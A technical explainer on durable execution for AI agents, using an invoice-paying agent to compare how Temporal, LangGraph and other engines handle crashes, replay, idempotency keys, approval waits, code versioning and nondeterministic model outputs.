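# Durable workflow execution for AI agents

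## What durable execution is and why agents need it

Durable execution is a way of running programs that stores the result of each completed step, so a run can continue after a crash, a restart or a wait of several weeks. Companies use it for processes such as order handling and customer sign-up, where a program calls several other systems in turn and must finish. Many now run AI agents on the same software. Software Engineering Daily's *Temporal and Durable Execution for AI Agents* (2026), which introduces an interview with a co-founder of Temporal, calls the open-source platform foundational infrastructure for agent workloads.

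### Agents, and an invoice for $500

An AI agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal" (Willison, 2025, *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*). A program sends a language model the goal and a list of tools for tasks such as reading a file, querying a database or sending an email. The model either names a tool to run or gives a final answer. If it names a tool, the program runs that tool, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. Unless a developer adds longer-term memory, that conversation is the model's only information about what the agent has already done.

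An agent that handles supplier invoices might read and check an invoice for $500, ask a manager for approval, pay, fetch the receipt and record the transaction in the company's books. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a nearly identical workflow to study what happens when a run breaks off and starts again. Repeating four of the five steps does little harm. A second reading of the invoice takes some computing time, a second request annoys the manager, and a duplicate entry in the books takes someone a minute to delete. But a second payment costs another $500, which the company gets back only if the supplier cooperates.

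An operation is consequential when its effects are hard or impossible to reverse. Examples include payments, sent emails, deletions without a backup and many deployments of software to live customers. These operations seem to be a small part of what agents do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that 0.8% of 998,481 tool calls made through the company's public API, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. Anthropic's own model classified the calls, and the company could not tell which actions were simulations. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, so the average is a poor guide to an agent whose job is paying bills. In the invoice run, one step in five is irreversible.

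### Where the run can break

*Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) names three reasons for a run to stop: a human approval, a crash, and preemption, where the platform takes the machine for other work. Any of these can interrupt the invoice agent, and the damage depends on when it happens.

- While the model is processing the invoice, nothing outside has changed, and another call puts things right.
- While the agent waits for the manager, a program that kept the request only in memory may disappear, leaving no run to receive the answer.
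- Between the approval and the payment, a crash can erase the fact that the manager agreed.
- Just after the bank has moved the money, a crash can come before the program stores the confirmation. To the restarted program, this looks exactly like a payment that never went out.
- Between the payment and the entry in the books, the money has gone and the accounts do not show it.

An agent that waits for days or weeks is almost certain to be interrupted. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) gives the example of a stock-ordering agent that waits two days for a manager to approve a price and three weeks for the goods. Hosting platforms shut down idle processes much sooner. Cloudflare's *Durable execution* documentation gives an inactivity limit of roughly 70 to 140 seconds, and code updates and restarts end processes once or twice a day regardless of activity. Stored data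 survives these interruptions, but variables in memory, timers and open requests do not, as Cloudflare's *Long-running agents* explains. An agent that keeps its place in the loop only in memory therefore loses it.

Plenty of agent work never gets near these limits. Anthropic reports that the median turn in Claude Code, its coding agent, lasted about 45 seconds. By early January 2026, though, the longest 0.1% of turns ran for more than 45 minutes, nearly twice the figure three months earlier. If a 45-second turn fails without changing anything outside the agent, the user can ask again.

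### What starting over costs

Many production systems also restart failed runs from the beginning. *Agent Reliability Is a Distributed Systems Problem*, from the security company Abnormal, describes an email classification agent that originally ran as a single job in a queue. When the agent failed after several steps, the next attempt began from the first step. The company found this reasonable while runs were short.

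Some arithmetic shows why it stops being reasonable. Suppose that a run has n steps and that each step fails with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt gets through all n steps with probability (1 − p)^n, so the program needs 1/(1 − p)^n attempts on average. Each attempt covers an average of (1 − (1 − p)^n)/p steps before it fails or finishes. Multiplying the two gives the expected number of step attempts when every failure sends the run back to the beginning:

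(1 − (1 − p)^n) / (p(1 − p)^n)

If the program instead stores each completed step and repeats only the one that failed, each step takes 1/(1 − p) tries on average, and the whole run takes n/(1 − p). With a failure rate of 1% per step:

| Steps in the run | Step attempts when restarting from scratch | Step attempts when resuming at the failed step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.15 | 5.05 |
| 100 | about 173 | about 101 |
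| 500 | about 15,100 | about 505 |

At 500 steps, the program needs about 152 attempts on average to finish. A real queue would stop retrying long before that, so in practice the task would never finish.

The calculation assumes that the program notices every failure, that a failed step leaves no partial effects, that every step takes the same amount of work and that storing results adds none. It also assumes that failures are independent, but an hour-long outage breaks one attempt after another, and a bug at step 40 stops every attempt that reaches it, whichever method the program uses. Finally, it treats n as fixed, although an agent that starts over may take a different number of steps. The figures therefore show how the work grows with the number of steps, but they are not a forecast for a particular agent.

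The invoice run needs stored progress because a program that starts over after step three may pay the supplier twice. The repeated work it saves is negligible, at a tenth of a step attempt.

### How a run stores its progress

The workflow is the program that decides which step comes next. A step is a recorded unit of work that interacts with the outside world. Temporal calls this an activity and lists model calls, database queries and file operations as examples. Cloudflare's *Build a Durable AI Agent* likewise treats every model call and every tool call as a step that the engine can retry separately.

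The engine records the run's steps, results, timers and messages in an append-only history. For the invoice, the history might contain the amount the model read, the request to the manager, the manager's answer two days later and the bank's confirmation number. Mistral AI's *Events*, the documentation for the company's own workflow engine, treats this history as the source of truth for the run's state.

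Some engines rebuild a run by replay, which means they run the workflow again from the start but take the results of completed steps from the history. This works only if the workflow makes the same decisions when it receives the same results. A model may give different answers to the same prompt, so the engine has to reuse the model's earlier answer from the history during a replay.

Other systems save checkpoints, which are copies of some of a run's state that the system can use to restore the run. LangGraph, a framework for building agents as graphs of operations, saves a checkpoint at the boundary of each round of operations.

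With either kind of record, a program can resume, that is, continue a stopped run from its recorded state. Checkpoints also allow a rollback, which returns the run to an earlier checkpoint and discards the state recorded after it, and a fork, which starts a second, separate continuation from that checkpoint. Resuming suits a run that was going well when the machine failed, while rollback suits a run that went wrong. Suppose the model misread the invoice and the supplier had asked for $50. The operator can roll the agent back to before the payment, but this removes the payment only from the agent's record, not from the bank's.

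### What a checkpoint restores

A checkpoint's recovery boundary is the set of things the checkpoint restores. Everything outside the boundary keeps its current state. Wu and colleagues examined 12 agent systems and found three kinds of boundary.

| Recovery boundary | Examples | What returns to its earlier state | What the boundary generally leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework state | LangGraph, CrewAI | Conversation, position in the workflow, results of earlier steps | Project files, running programs |
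| Workspace files | Hermes, Cline | The files in the agent's project folder, sometimes with part of the conversation | Program memory, installed software, files elsewhere |
| Whole machine | E2B | The file system and memory of an isolated machine, including running programs | Anything the framework stores on another computer |

Each product narrows these boundaries further. Hermes, for instance, skips individual files larger than 10 MB. Cline, a coding agent, lets its user restore the files, the task history or both.

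In the model Wu and colleagues build from this, an agent system consists of several components that change separately, such as the conversation, the files and the running tools. A checkpoint covers some set K of these components. After a rollback, the components in K return to their checkpointed state, while those outside K may keep their current state, restart from an earlier one or be rebuilt from another source. The agent then continues from a combination of states that may never have existed at any single moment of the original run.

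Suppose the company's books are a spreadsheet in the agent's project folder. If the operator rolls back only the framework state to a point before the last step, the new entry stays in the spreadsheet but disappears from the conversation, so the agent is likely to enter it again. If the operator restores only the files, the entry disappears while the conversation still shows the job as done. A snapshot of the whole machine avoids both mistakes if the conversation is also on that machine, but it takes more time and storage.

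None of the three boundaries includes the outside world: the bank, the supplier's mailbox, the manager's memory of having said yes. A change there is an external effect, and restoring a checkpoint of the agent's machine won't bring the $500 back. The company can instead take a new action that offsets the old one, such as obtaining a refund. Engineers call this compensation.

### Where the idea came from

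Databases had to survive crashes long before agents did. In *The Transaction Concept*, Gray (1981) defined a transaction as a change of state that happens completely or not at all, survives failures, and leaves the data correct. To provide this, a database keeps a log of its changes. System R, an experimental database at IBM, combined such a log with checkpoints so that it could redo finished work and undo unfinished work after a crash (Gray et al., 1981). It could undo work because it controlled all the data involved.

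Researchers then studied programs that run on several machines and exchange messages. Johnson (1989), in *Distributed System Fault Tolerance Using Message Logging and Checkpointing*, developed methods that let such programs survive failures without special hardware. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) divides the field into protocols that rely on checkpoints alone and protocols that also log nondeterministic events, which might turn out differently in a second run. A model call fits that description, and an engine that records the model's answer for use in a replay is applying the second approach.

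Workflow engines turned these techniques into products. On a podcast from the consultancy Thoughtworks, the engineers Brandon Cook and John Coleman traced the history from database transactions, through systems that replayed a stored log, to Cadence, the Uber platform that Temporal grew out of. Coleman saw little new in the concepts. In his account, the benefit is that the platform handles failures, retries and recovery, which each team used to write its own code for.

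### What the evidence can show

Judging whether durable execution works for agents requires looking at both design and observed behaviour. An engine's documentation shows what its developers intended and what they require of users, but it is weak evidence of how the engine behaves, since Khan's measurements found frameworks that depart from their own written claims. Measurements of models are needed only to show how often a repeated call returns a different result, and they apply to the models and settings tested.

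A proof covers every possible run of a mathematical model if its assumptions hold, but it applies to the shipped software only if someone has shown that the code matches the model. Khan lists separately what the paper proves, what a program checked exhaustively on a formal model, and what tests measured in five frameworks at fixed versions. In a fault test, researchers stop a program at a chosen moment and count, for example, how many payments went out. One double payment shows that the tested version can fail, but clean runs don't rule out failure, and neither result measures how often it fails in ordinary use.

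Prototypes show whether a method can work at all. *AgentRewind* (2026), for example, returns an agent's conversation and working environment to the same checkpoint together, but it does so in an environment that the system controls, unlike a bank. Company reports and incident accounts come from settings with real money and real data, but companies choose what to publish, and incident reports rarely include the number of runs in which nothing went wrong.

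## How a replay engine runs, pauses and resumes an agent

Temporal's public documentation and sample code are detailed enough for a reader to follow one agent run event by event. The other engines differ from Temporal mainly in where they store the record of a run and what restarts the run after a crash.

### The server, the workers and the history

Temporal divides the work between a server, which stores the history, and workers, which are processes that run the company's own code. A run of the invoice agent proceeds as follows:

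1. A client asks the server to start the run, and the server stores the input as the first event in the history.
2. A worker runs the workflow until it reaches a step, such as a model call, and sends the server a command to schedule that step.
3. The server adds the step's name and arguments to the history and puts the step in a queue.
4. A worker, possibly a different one, takes the step from the queue, calls the model and reports the answer.
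5. The server appends the answer to the history, and the workflow continues to its next step.

Temporal's *Event History walkthrough with the Python SDK* follows a pizza order through this cycle. Adding up the pizza prices produces no event because any worker can repeat the sum from the same input.

In pseudocode, the invoice agent is a short loop. It follows the sample agent that Temporal (2025) published in *Of course you can build dynamic AI agents with Temporal*, with an approval added before any payment:

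```
workflow handle_invoice(invoice):
    conversation = [task, invoice]
    loop:
        answer = step(call_model, conversation)
        if answer is final:
            return answer
        if answer.tool is pay:
            step(ask_manager, answer)
            wait for the manager's signal, at most 7 days
            if the manager has not approved:
                return "not paid"
            answer.arguments.key = invoice.number
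        result = step(answer.tool, answer.arguments)
        add answer and result to conversation
```

The recording and the replay both happen inside `step`. Leaving out timers and signals, it works roughly like this:

```
function step(name, arguments):
    if the history has a command at this position:
        if that command is not "schedule name":
            raise a non-determinism error
    else:
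        append "schedule name, arguments" to the history
    if the history has no result for this step:
        pause until the server has stored one
    return the stored result
```

On a first run, the history has nothing at the current position, so the engine schedules the step and waits. After a crash, a worker downloads the history and restarts the workflow from the top. The engine matches each call to `step` with its recorded command and returns the recorded result immediately. Once the worker passes the last recorded event, it has reached the point where the run broke off, and it starts scheduling steps again.

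The complete history of a successful invoice run looks like this, without the events that Temporal adds for its own bookkeeping:

| No. | Event | What the server stores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run started | The task and the invoice |
| 2 | Step scheduled | First model call, with the conversation so far |
| 3 | Step completed | The model's answer: pay the supplier $500 |
| 4 | Step scheduled | Request to the manager |
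| 5 | Step completed | Request sent |
| 6 | Timer started | Seven days |
| 7 | Signal received | The manager's approval, two days later |
| 8 | Timer cancelled | |
| 9 | Step scheduled | Payment of $500, with the invoice number as its key |
| 10 | Step completed | The bank's confirmation number |
| 11 | Step scheduled | Second model call |
| 12 | Step completed | The model's answer: fetch the receipt |
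| 13 | Step scheduled | Receipt download |
| 14 | Step completed | The receipt |
| 15 | Step scheduled | Third model call |
| 16 | Step completed | The model's answer: record the payment |
| 17 | Step scheduled | Entry in the books |
| 18 | Step completed | The entry's number |
| 19 | Step scheduled | Fourth model call |
| 20 | Step completed | The model's final answer |
| 21 | Run completed | The result |

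According to Temporal's *Events and Event History*, the server records the start of a step only when it records the outcome. The history therefore ends at event 9 whether a payment is under way or still waiting in the queue.

### Two crashes

Suppose first that the worker crashes during the second model call, between events 11 and 12. The server can't detect the crash directly, so it waits until the step's time limit runs out (30 seconds in Temporal's sample agent) and then gives the model call to another worker. If a worker crashes while running the workflow itself, the server waits 10 seconds by default. The new answer to the model call becomes event 12, and a worker replays the run up to that point. The model may have produced a different answer just before the crash, but nothing had acted on it.

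Now suppose the worker crashes after the bank has moved the money but before the server has stored event 10. The server again waits until the time limit passes and hands the step to another worker, which sends the bank a second request for $500.

| | Crash during the second model call | Crash after the bank has paid |
|---|---|---|
| Last event in the history | 11 | 9 |
| What the replay takes from the history | First model answer, approval, payment | First model answer, approval |
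| What runs again | The second model call | The payment |
| Cost of the repetition | One model call | $500, unless the bank recognises the repeat |

This is why Temporal guarantees only that a step runs at least once. Temporal's *Activity Definition* says the workflow will observe one completion of a step that can be retried, though the step may run several times. Even without a worker crash, if the bank takes 40 seconds to respond and the time limit is 30, the server can start a second attempt while the first is still in progress.

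An idempotency key lets the bank recognise the second request. In the invoice run it works in this order:

1. The workflow puts the key in the payment's arguments, and the server stores them in event 9 before any attempt begins.
2. The first attempt sends $500 and the key to the bank. The bank stores the key and pays.
3. The worker crashes, and the server starts a second attempt with the arguments from event 9, so the key is the same.
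4. The bank finds the key in its records and doesn't pay again. The worker reports the earlier payment as the result, and the server stores event 10.

The protection comes from the bank. If the bank ignores such keys, or deletes them before the retry arrives, the second payment goes through.

Temporal suggests making the key from the IDs of the run and the step, which stay the same across all attempts at one step. But if the model requests payment of the same invoice again three turns later, that request is a new step with a new ID, so the bank will treat it as a new payment. A reset, Temporal's form of rollback, causes the same problem because it copies the history up to a chosen point into a new run. If an operator resets the invoice run to a point before event 9, there will be a second payment step under a new run ID. A key made from the invoice number prevents the second payment in both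 cases. If the company pays in instalments, the key also needs the instalment number, or the bank will reject the second instalment as a repeat.

Developers can also choose not to repeat the step. AWS's *Idempotency and retries* describes two settings for durable functions on AWS Lambda, Amazon's service for running code on demand. By default, the software sends a record that a step is starting and runs the step without waiting for confirmation. If the step is interrupted, the replay runs it again. Under the at-most-once setting, the software waits until the platform has stored the start record before running the step. If a replay then finds a start record but no result, it raises an error instead of rerunning the step. The developer also has to turn off retries, because the at-most-once limit applies to each attempt separately.

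With this combination, a crash after the start is stored but before the request goes to the bank leaves the invoice unpaid, so AWS's claim that the step runs exactly once is too strong. The setting suits a bank that doesn't support keys, provided someone checks with the bank after each interruption. For services that support keys, AWS advises generating the key in a separate step before the payment. If the workflow generated a random key outside a step, the key would change on every replay, and the bank would accept each new one.

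### Why the workflow must be deterministic

Temporal defines a workflow as deterministic if it issues the same commands in the same order whenever it has the same input. Model calls don't have to be deterministic because they run inside steps. The model's choice of tool is unpredictable, but once event 3 is in the history, every replay leads to the same $500 request to the manager.

Temporal illustrates this with an AI travel agent that books flights to Whistler in Canada and crashes before it finds a hotel. An agent that starts over may choose Japan and book a second set of flights, whereas one that replays its history looks for a hotel in Whistler. Temporal is promoting its own product, but the argument follows from the product's design.

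The sample code in the same post also shows how easily a developer can break the rule. Its loop runs until a function determines that the agent has achieved its goal, and the post suggests that this function might call a model. If the function calls the model directly, outside a step, a replay may get a different answer and run the loop a different number of times.

Clocks, random numbers and database reads cause the same problem. *Demystifying Determinism in Durable Execution* (Vanlightly, 2025) describes an order program that charges a discounted price until a promotion ends. The first run charges the customer on the last day of the promotion and then fails. The replay a day later takes the full-price branch, finds no stored result for a full-price charge, and charges the customer again.

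In Vanlightly's second example, the program checks whether the customer has enough loyalty points to pay for the order. The first run deducts the points and then fails to send the receipt. The replay reads the balance that the first run reduced and charges the customer's credit card as well. Both bugs disappear if the program reads the date and the balance in recorded steps.

Temporal's replay check would stop some of these double charges. During a replay, Temporal compares each command with the event at the same position in the history and reports a non-determinism error if they don't match. In Temporal's example, a workflow draws a random number to decide whether to wait four hours before running a report. It draws 84 the first time and starts a timer. On replay it draws 14, skips the timer and tries to schedule the report where the history has a timer, so the replay can't continue.

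By default, this error doesn't end the run. The server keeps retrying the replay, but the run makes no progress until someone fixes the code.

When Temporal compares a replay with the history, it matches steps by type and ID and ignores their arguments. If a replay schedules a payment of $450 where the history has one of $500, the workflow receives the result of the $500 payment without any error. If an agent runs all its tools through one generic step type, with the tool's name as an argument, the check also misses a change of tool. Giving each tool its own step type, as Temporal's sample does, lets the engine detect that change.

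### Waiting for the manager

A signal is a message that someone outside the run sends to it. Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent* gives a small working example. A user asks the agent to delete all test data from a production database, the model proposes an action, and if the action is risky, the workflow waits for a signal with a person's decision. Each approval request has an ID, and the workflow ignores any decision whose ID doesn't match the pending request's, so a late response to an old request can't approve a new action. If nobody responds within five minutes, the run ends without taking the action. The developer can extend that limit to hours or days.

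Waiting uses almost no computing resources. When the workflow reaches the wait, the worker hands the task back to the server and is free for other work, as Temporal's *Reliable document approvals with human-in-the-loop workflows* explains. The server creates a new task when the signal arrives or the timer runs out. The server keeps the timer in its records, so it still fires even if every worker was down in the meantime.

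In *What is missing in my understanding of determinism and event History*, a user on Temporal's forum expected that after a crash, the signal would have to arrive again at exactly the same moment. The user's test showed that nobody had to resend it. The server had stored the signal in the history, just as it stores the manager's approval as event 7, and the replay delivers it from there.

Replay also ties the approval to a specific action. The manager approved the payment recorded in event 3, and after the wait the workflow reads that payment from the history instead of calling the model again, which might return a different amount.

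However, the stored answer can go out of date. If the supplier issues a corrected invoice during the two days, every replay still returns the original $500. The workflow needs a new step after the wait to check that the invoice is still valid.

An approval is more useful if the record shows who gave it. Temporal has a feature that adds the sender's identity to each event. The server takes the identity from the caller's login, so the client program can't forge it. An administrator has to enable the feature, which entered pre-release in April 2026.

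### Retries and the size of the history

By default, Temporal retries a failing step until it succeeds, as its *What is idempotency?* describes. The delay between attempts grows, and a developer can limit the number of attempts or mark certain errors as permanent. Cloudflare's sample agent retries a model call up to three times and a tool call up to twice.

Retries multiply when several layers of software each have their own. If the engine runs a step up to four times and the model provider's client makes up to three attempts each time, a failing service can receive 12 requests. *Durable Execution with Temporal*, Pydantic's guide to running Pydantic AI agents on Temporal, recommends turning off the client's retries.

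Retries only help with failures that the program can detect. If the model reads $50 as $500, the engine still records the call as successful, stores the wrong amount and returns it in every replay.

The size of a step determines how much a retry repeats. Temporal gives the example of a step that looks something up in a database, calls another service and writes the answer to a file. If the write fails, the retry also repeats the lookup and the call. Three separate steps would avoid this but add events to the history.

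According to Temporal's *Workflow Execution limits*, that history can hold at most 51,200 events or 50 MB, with warnings from 10,240 events or 10 MB. The event limit leaves plenty of room for most agents. One turn with a model call and a tool call produces about 12 events, including the engine's own bookkeeping, so a run could last more than 4,000 turns before reaching it.

The limit in megabytes comes much sooner, because Temporal stores the arguments of every step and the arguments of a model call usually include the whole conversation. Suppose that each turn adds s kilobytes to the conversation. The model calls in n turns then store

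s × (1 + 2 + … + n) = s × n(n + 1)/2 kilobytes.

If each turn adds 10 KB to the conversation, the history passes 10 MB at turn 45 and 50 MB at turn 100. A single step's data also can't exceed 2 MB, but the conversation doesn't reach that size until turn 200.

Developers have two main ways around this. They can store the conversation elsewhere and put only a reference to it in the history, which Temporal has supported directly since April 2026, according to its release list. A replay then also depends on that second store. Or they can use Continue-As-New, a Temporal operation that closes the current run and starts another with an empty history. The workflow has to pass the new run whatever the agent still needs, such as a summary of the conversation and a list of payments already made.

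### Changing the code or the prompt during a run

An agent that waits for weeks will probably still be running when its developers release a new version. Suppose the company adds a fraud check before the request to the manager while 40 invoices are waiting for approval. When a manager approves one of them, a worker replays that run with the new code. The workflow tries to schedule the fraud check where the history has the request to the manager, which causes a non-determinism error. All 40 runs will get stuck this way.

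Even small changes can have this effect. In *runReplayHistory accuses non-determinism for condition() with timeout*, a post on Temporal's forum, a developer had added a time limit to an existing wait so that a run couldn't hang forever. The limit introduced a timer that the old histories didn't contain, and the developer's automated tests, which replayed stored histories against every proposed change, reported the error.

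Temporal offers two remedies. With patching, the new code keeps the old path for existing runs and uses the new path for the rest. With pinning, each run stays on the version of the code where it started, and the company keeps workers for the old version going until those runs finish. Temporal's *Worker Versioning* recommends pinning agents that run for weeks and moving them to the new version whenever they use Continue-As-New. Pinning became generally available in March 2026, but the move at Continue-As-New was still in public preview in August.

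Temporal's *Upgrade on Continue-as-New* lists two limitations of that move. A sleeping run doesn't detect the new version until something wakes it, and the new code has to accept the input that the old code passes on. Pinning can also prolong a security flaw. If the old version lets instructions hidden in an invoice influence the agent, every pinned run keeps that weakness until it ends or moves to a new version.

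Changing the prompt causes no error if the workflow passes the prompt to the model call as an argument. Completed calls keep their stored answers, queued calls keep the old prompt through all their retries, and only later calls get the new one. A single run can therefore contain an approval request written under the old prompt and a payment decision made under the new one. If the prompt is instead part of the step's code, even a retry of an old call may use the new prompt. A company that wants to know which prompt led to a payment has to store the prompt's version with each model call.

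In Pydantic's integration, renaming an agent or its toolsets is riskier than rewording a prompt. Step names are derived from the agent's and toolsets' names, so changing either breaks runs in progress.

### Where other engines keep the record

| Engine | Where it stores progress | What it stores | What restarts a run after a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | A separate server | The scheduling and result of each step | The server, through another worker |
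| Restate | A separate server in front of the agent | A journal of step results | The server |
| DBOS | The application's database | The result of each step | A library inside the application |
| Cloudflare Workflows | Cloudflare's platform | The result of each named step | The platform |
| Azure Durable Functions | Storage connected to Microsoft's platform | A history of events | The platform |
| AWS Lambda durable functions | Amazon's platform | The start and result of each step | The platform |
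| LangGraph | A database that the developer chooses | The state after each superstep | The developer's own application |

The first six engines all reuse the stored results of completed steps and differ mainly in practical ways. Restate's server receives requests and passes them to the agent, much as a message broker would. It can shut down an agent that is waiting for approval and call it again when the answer arrives. Ewen, van Dongen and Shilman, who all work on Restate, point out in *Durable AI Loops* (2025) that this saves money on platforms that charge by the millisecond. In June 2025, Restate couldn't handle a model's request for several tools at once without extra code, because the tools might finish in a different order on replay.

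DBOS needs no separate server, which helps when a step only changes data in the database that also holds the engine's records. One transaction can then save both the change and the step's result, so a crash cannot leave one saved without the other. This could protect an update to the company's books, but not a payment at an outside bank. DBOS's *Durable Execution for Building Crashproof AI Agents* promises "no duplicate refunds" from a durable system, but for outside payments this is true only if the payment service recognises repeated requests.

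Cloudflare looks up stored results by step name. Its sample agent names each tool step using the turn number and an ID from the model's answer. The name stays the same on replay only because the model's answer is also stored. Progress messages to the user are not steps in this sample, so the user may see the same message twice after a crash.

Microsoft's Azure Durable Functions replays an orchestrator function and leaves calls to outside systems to separate activity functions. Dapr, an open-source runtime, has a similar division, documented in its *Workflow Protocol*. In Dapr, the code that replays must not have side effects, and an activity may run again if a worker crashes before reporting its result.

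LangGraph relies on checkpoints instead. It calls each round of operations, which may run in parallel, a superstep. The developer chooses when to save the state, as LangChain's *Durability* sets out:

- In `sync` mode, LangGraph finishes saving before the next superstep starts.
- In `async` mode, it saves while the next superstep is running. A developer's post on the Chinese site Juejin, *三种持久化模式的差异*, gives this as the default.
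- In `exit` mode, it saves only when the graph stops, whether because it has finished, hit an error or paused for a person.

Suppose the payment is its own superstep. In `exit` mode, a crash at any point after the payment loses all progress since the graph last started or paused, including the record that the bank has paid. In `async` mode, the next superstep can begin before the payment's checkpoint is saved, and a crash before that save completes makes the agent pay again. In `sync` mode, the only remaining risk of paying twice is a crash after the bank pays but before the checkpoint is saved, and Temporal has the same risk. Vadim, in *Durable Execution in LangGraph*, therefore recommends `sync` for any workflow where a lost checkpoint would duplicate an email or a payment.

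### Whether checkpoints count as durable execution

LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, and the vendors of replay engines disagree about whether this amounts to durable execution. LangGraph's *Durable Execution* page says developers already have it if they use a checkpointer, the component that saves the state. Schneider (2026) argues in *Checkpoints Are Not Durable Execution* that LangGraph, CrewAI and Google ADK fall short in production because they save state but leave the developer to detect failures, restart runs and prevent duplicates. His sequel, *Still Not Durable*, extends the same criticism to frameworks from Microsoft and Amazon.

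Restate's *Agent checkpointing is far from production-grade resiliency* says that a restored agent returns to its last save point and loses any work done since then. It also says that developers are left with 80% of the hard work, but that passage gives no measurement to support the figure.

All of them have a commercial interest. Schneider co-founded Diagrid, whose product adds durable execution to these same frameworks, as Fussell announced in *Durable Execution, Now Built for Agents*. Restate sells a competing engine, and LangChain earns money from hosting agents.

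The critics are right that LangGraph can't restart a crashed agent by itself. Its library runs inside the application, so it stops when the application does. Another program has to detect the crash and call the graph again with the right ID. Temporal's server does this automatically. If the invoice agent crashes on a Friday night, Temporal continues the run as soon as a worker is available. Without a program to restart it, a LangGraph agent may not resume until Monday.

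The critics' point about lost work depends on how the developer has written the agent. If one LangGraph operation calls the model, makes a bank payment and updates the ledger, a crash near the end can make all three run again. A Temporal step that does all three has the same problem. LangChain tells developers to put side effects and nondeterministic operations into separate tasks and keep the rest deterministic, which is close to Temporal's rule for workflows.

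Replay engines have even less of an advantage in preventing duplicate outside effects. A replay engine also repeats a payment if it crashes before storing the result, and both Temporal and LangChain recommend idempotency keys. Engines do have an advantage when two processes try to continue the same conversation at once. For instance, Restate's Virtual Objects allow only one running instance per session and queue the other requests.

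So whether LangGraph qualifies depends on what the term requires. If the system only has to store completed work and continue from it after a crash, LangGraph qualifies in `sync` mode, and in `async` mode with a small risk of losing a checkpoint. It doesn't qualify in `exit` mode, because a crash mid-run leaves no checkpoint of the work since the last start or pause. If the system must also restart automatically, LangGraph needs another program to restart it.

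Developers can use an agent framework together with a replay engine. By December 2026, Temporal's *Durable AI* listed integrations with LangGraph, Google ADK, the OpenAI Agents SDK, the Claude Agent SDK, Pydantic AI, Microsoft Agent Framework and several others. Temporal's *LangGraph integration* recommends an in-memory checkpointer for LangGraph agents that need one. The graph still determines the order of the agent's operations, and Temporal's history becomes the durable record of the run.

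## Measurements of model calls that change when repeated

A replay engine stores the model's answers because a second call with the same prompt may return something different. The answers still vary when developers turn off the deliberate randomness in the model's output. For an agent that pays invoices, this matters when the variation changes the payment request so that the bank no longer recognises it as a repeat.

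### Why temperature zero is not enough

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how the software chooses among them. Above zero, the software picks a token at random, favouring those with high scores. At zero, it always picks the highest-scoring token, so the same prompt should always give the same text.

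The scores come from very long sums, and the computer rounds as it adds. Suppose it keeps three significant digits. Then 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it first adds the two 4s and then adds the 8 to 1,000, the result rounds to 1,010. BF16, a common number format for running models, keeps eight significant binary digits, which is less precise than three decimal digits.

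The order of the additions depends on what else the server is doing. Servers process requests from many users in batches, and the programs that do the arithmetic on the graphics chips, called kernels, split up a sum differently for different batch sizes. The numbers in the invoice agent's prompt calculation may therefore be added in one order when the server is quiet and another when it is busy. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) names this as the main reason nearly all model services give varying answers at temperature zero. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), about the serving software SGLang, adopts the same explanation.

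An older explanation for why repeated calls give different results is the timing of parallel work on the chip. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give this explanation in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*. Thinking Machines Lab quotes their passage in a post and disagrees, arguing that the kernels a model uses to generate text add numbers in a fixed order for a given batch, so the same batch always gives the same result.

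In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) sent one prompt to a model on an Nvidia H100 chip with no other requests in the batch. Three runs at temperature zero produced three different texts. The differences disappeared when the researchers disabled the chip's default attention kernel and a reduced-precision format. They did not establish what inside the kernel caused the differences.

A rounding difference changes the text only when two tokens are almost tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run on the same question, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the two runs continued from different words.

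### How often the text changes

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, 1,000 times at temperature zero. The answers, each 1,000 tokens long, included 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". When the lab switched to kernels that add numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. This is strong evidence that the differences came from changes in the order of addition, but a single prompt can't show how often answers differ in general.

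Yuan and colleagues tested four smaller models, of 7 or 8 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming problems. They used 12 configurations, combining two types of chip, two or four chips at a time, and three batch sizes. One reasoning model's output differed between configurations on more than 90% of the problems in a mathematics test. On a harder test with 30 problems, the model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across configurations, or nearly three problems. With FP32, a number format that keeps far more digits, the share of problems with differing outputs in the first test fell to 2.2%.

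Qi and colleagues kept the hardware and batch size fixed and changed only the other requests in the batch. They repeated each request ten times and compared every pair of runs. Only 52.59% of the pairs had identical text. In a separate test with one model split across two chips, agreement fell from 100% for a request processed alone to 21.8% in batches of eight. These figures are percentages of matching pairs, so they aren't directly comparable to the 90% from Yuan and colleagues, which is the percentage of problems where any of 12 runs differed.

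Long answers account for much of the variation between repeated calls. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time, then repeated them with ordinary batching. The two outputs usually matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, but after it almost no tokens matched at the same position. A 50-token payment request is therefore much more likely to come out the same than a 5,000-token chain of reasoning, unless the model writes the reasoning first and bases the request on it.

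### How often the action changes

Qi and colleagues also checked 188 queries from a benchmark in which the model has to call a function. Changing the dimensions of the batch altered the function call itself in two of them, or one in 94. Agents make many calls, and if each call independently has a one-in-94 chance of being sensitive in this way, a run with 50 calls has a 41% chance of containing at least one sensitive call.

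Many agents run at a temperature above zero, which deliberately adds randomness. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested six models on 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact or scheduling a meeting, and repeated each task ten times at temperature 1.0. The tools were simulated and always returned the same result for the same input. The order of tool calls was fairly stable, with an average similarity of 0.87 out of 1. The arguments varied more, averaging 0.69, and the final text matched exactly in fewer than 5% of comparisons. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so these values may not hold for newer ones.

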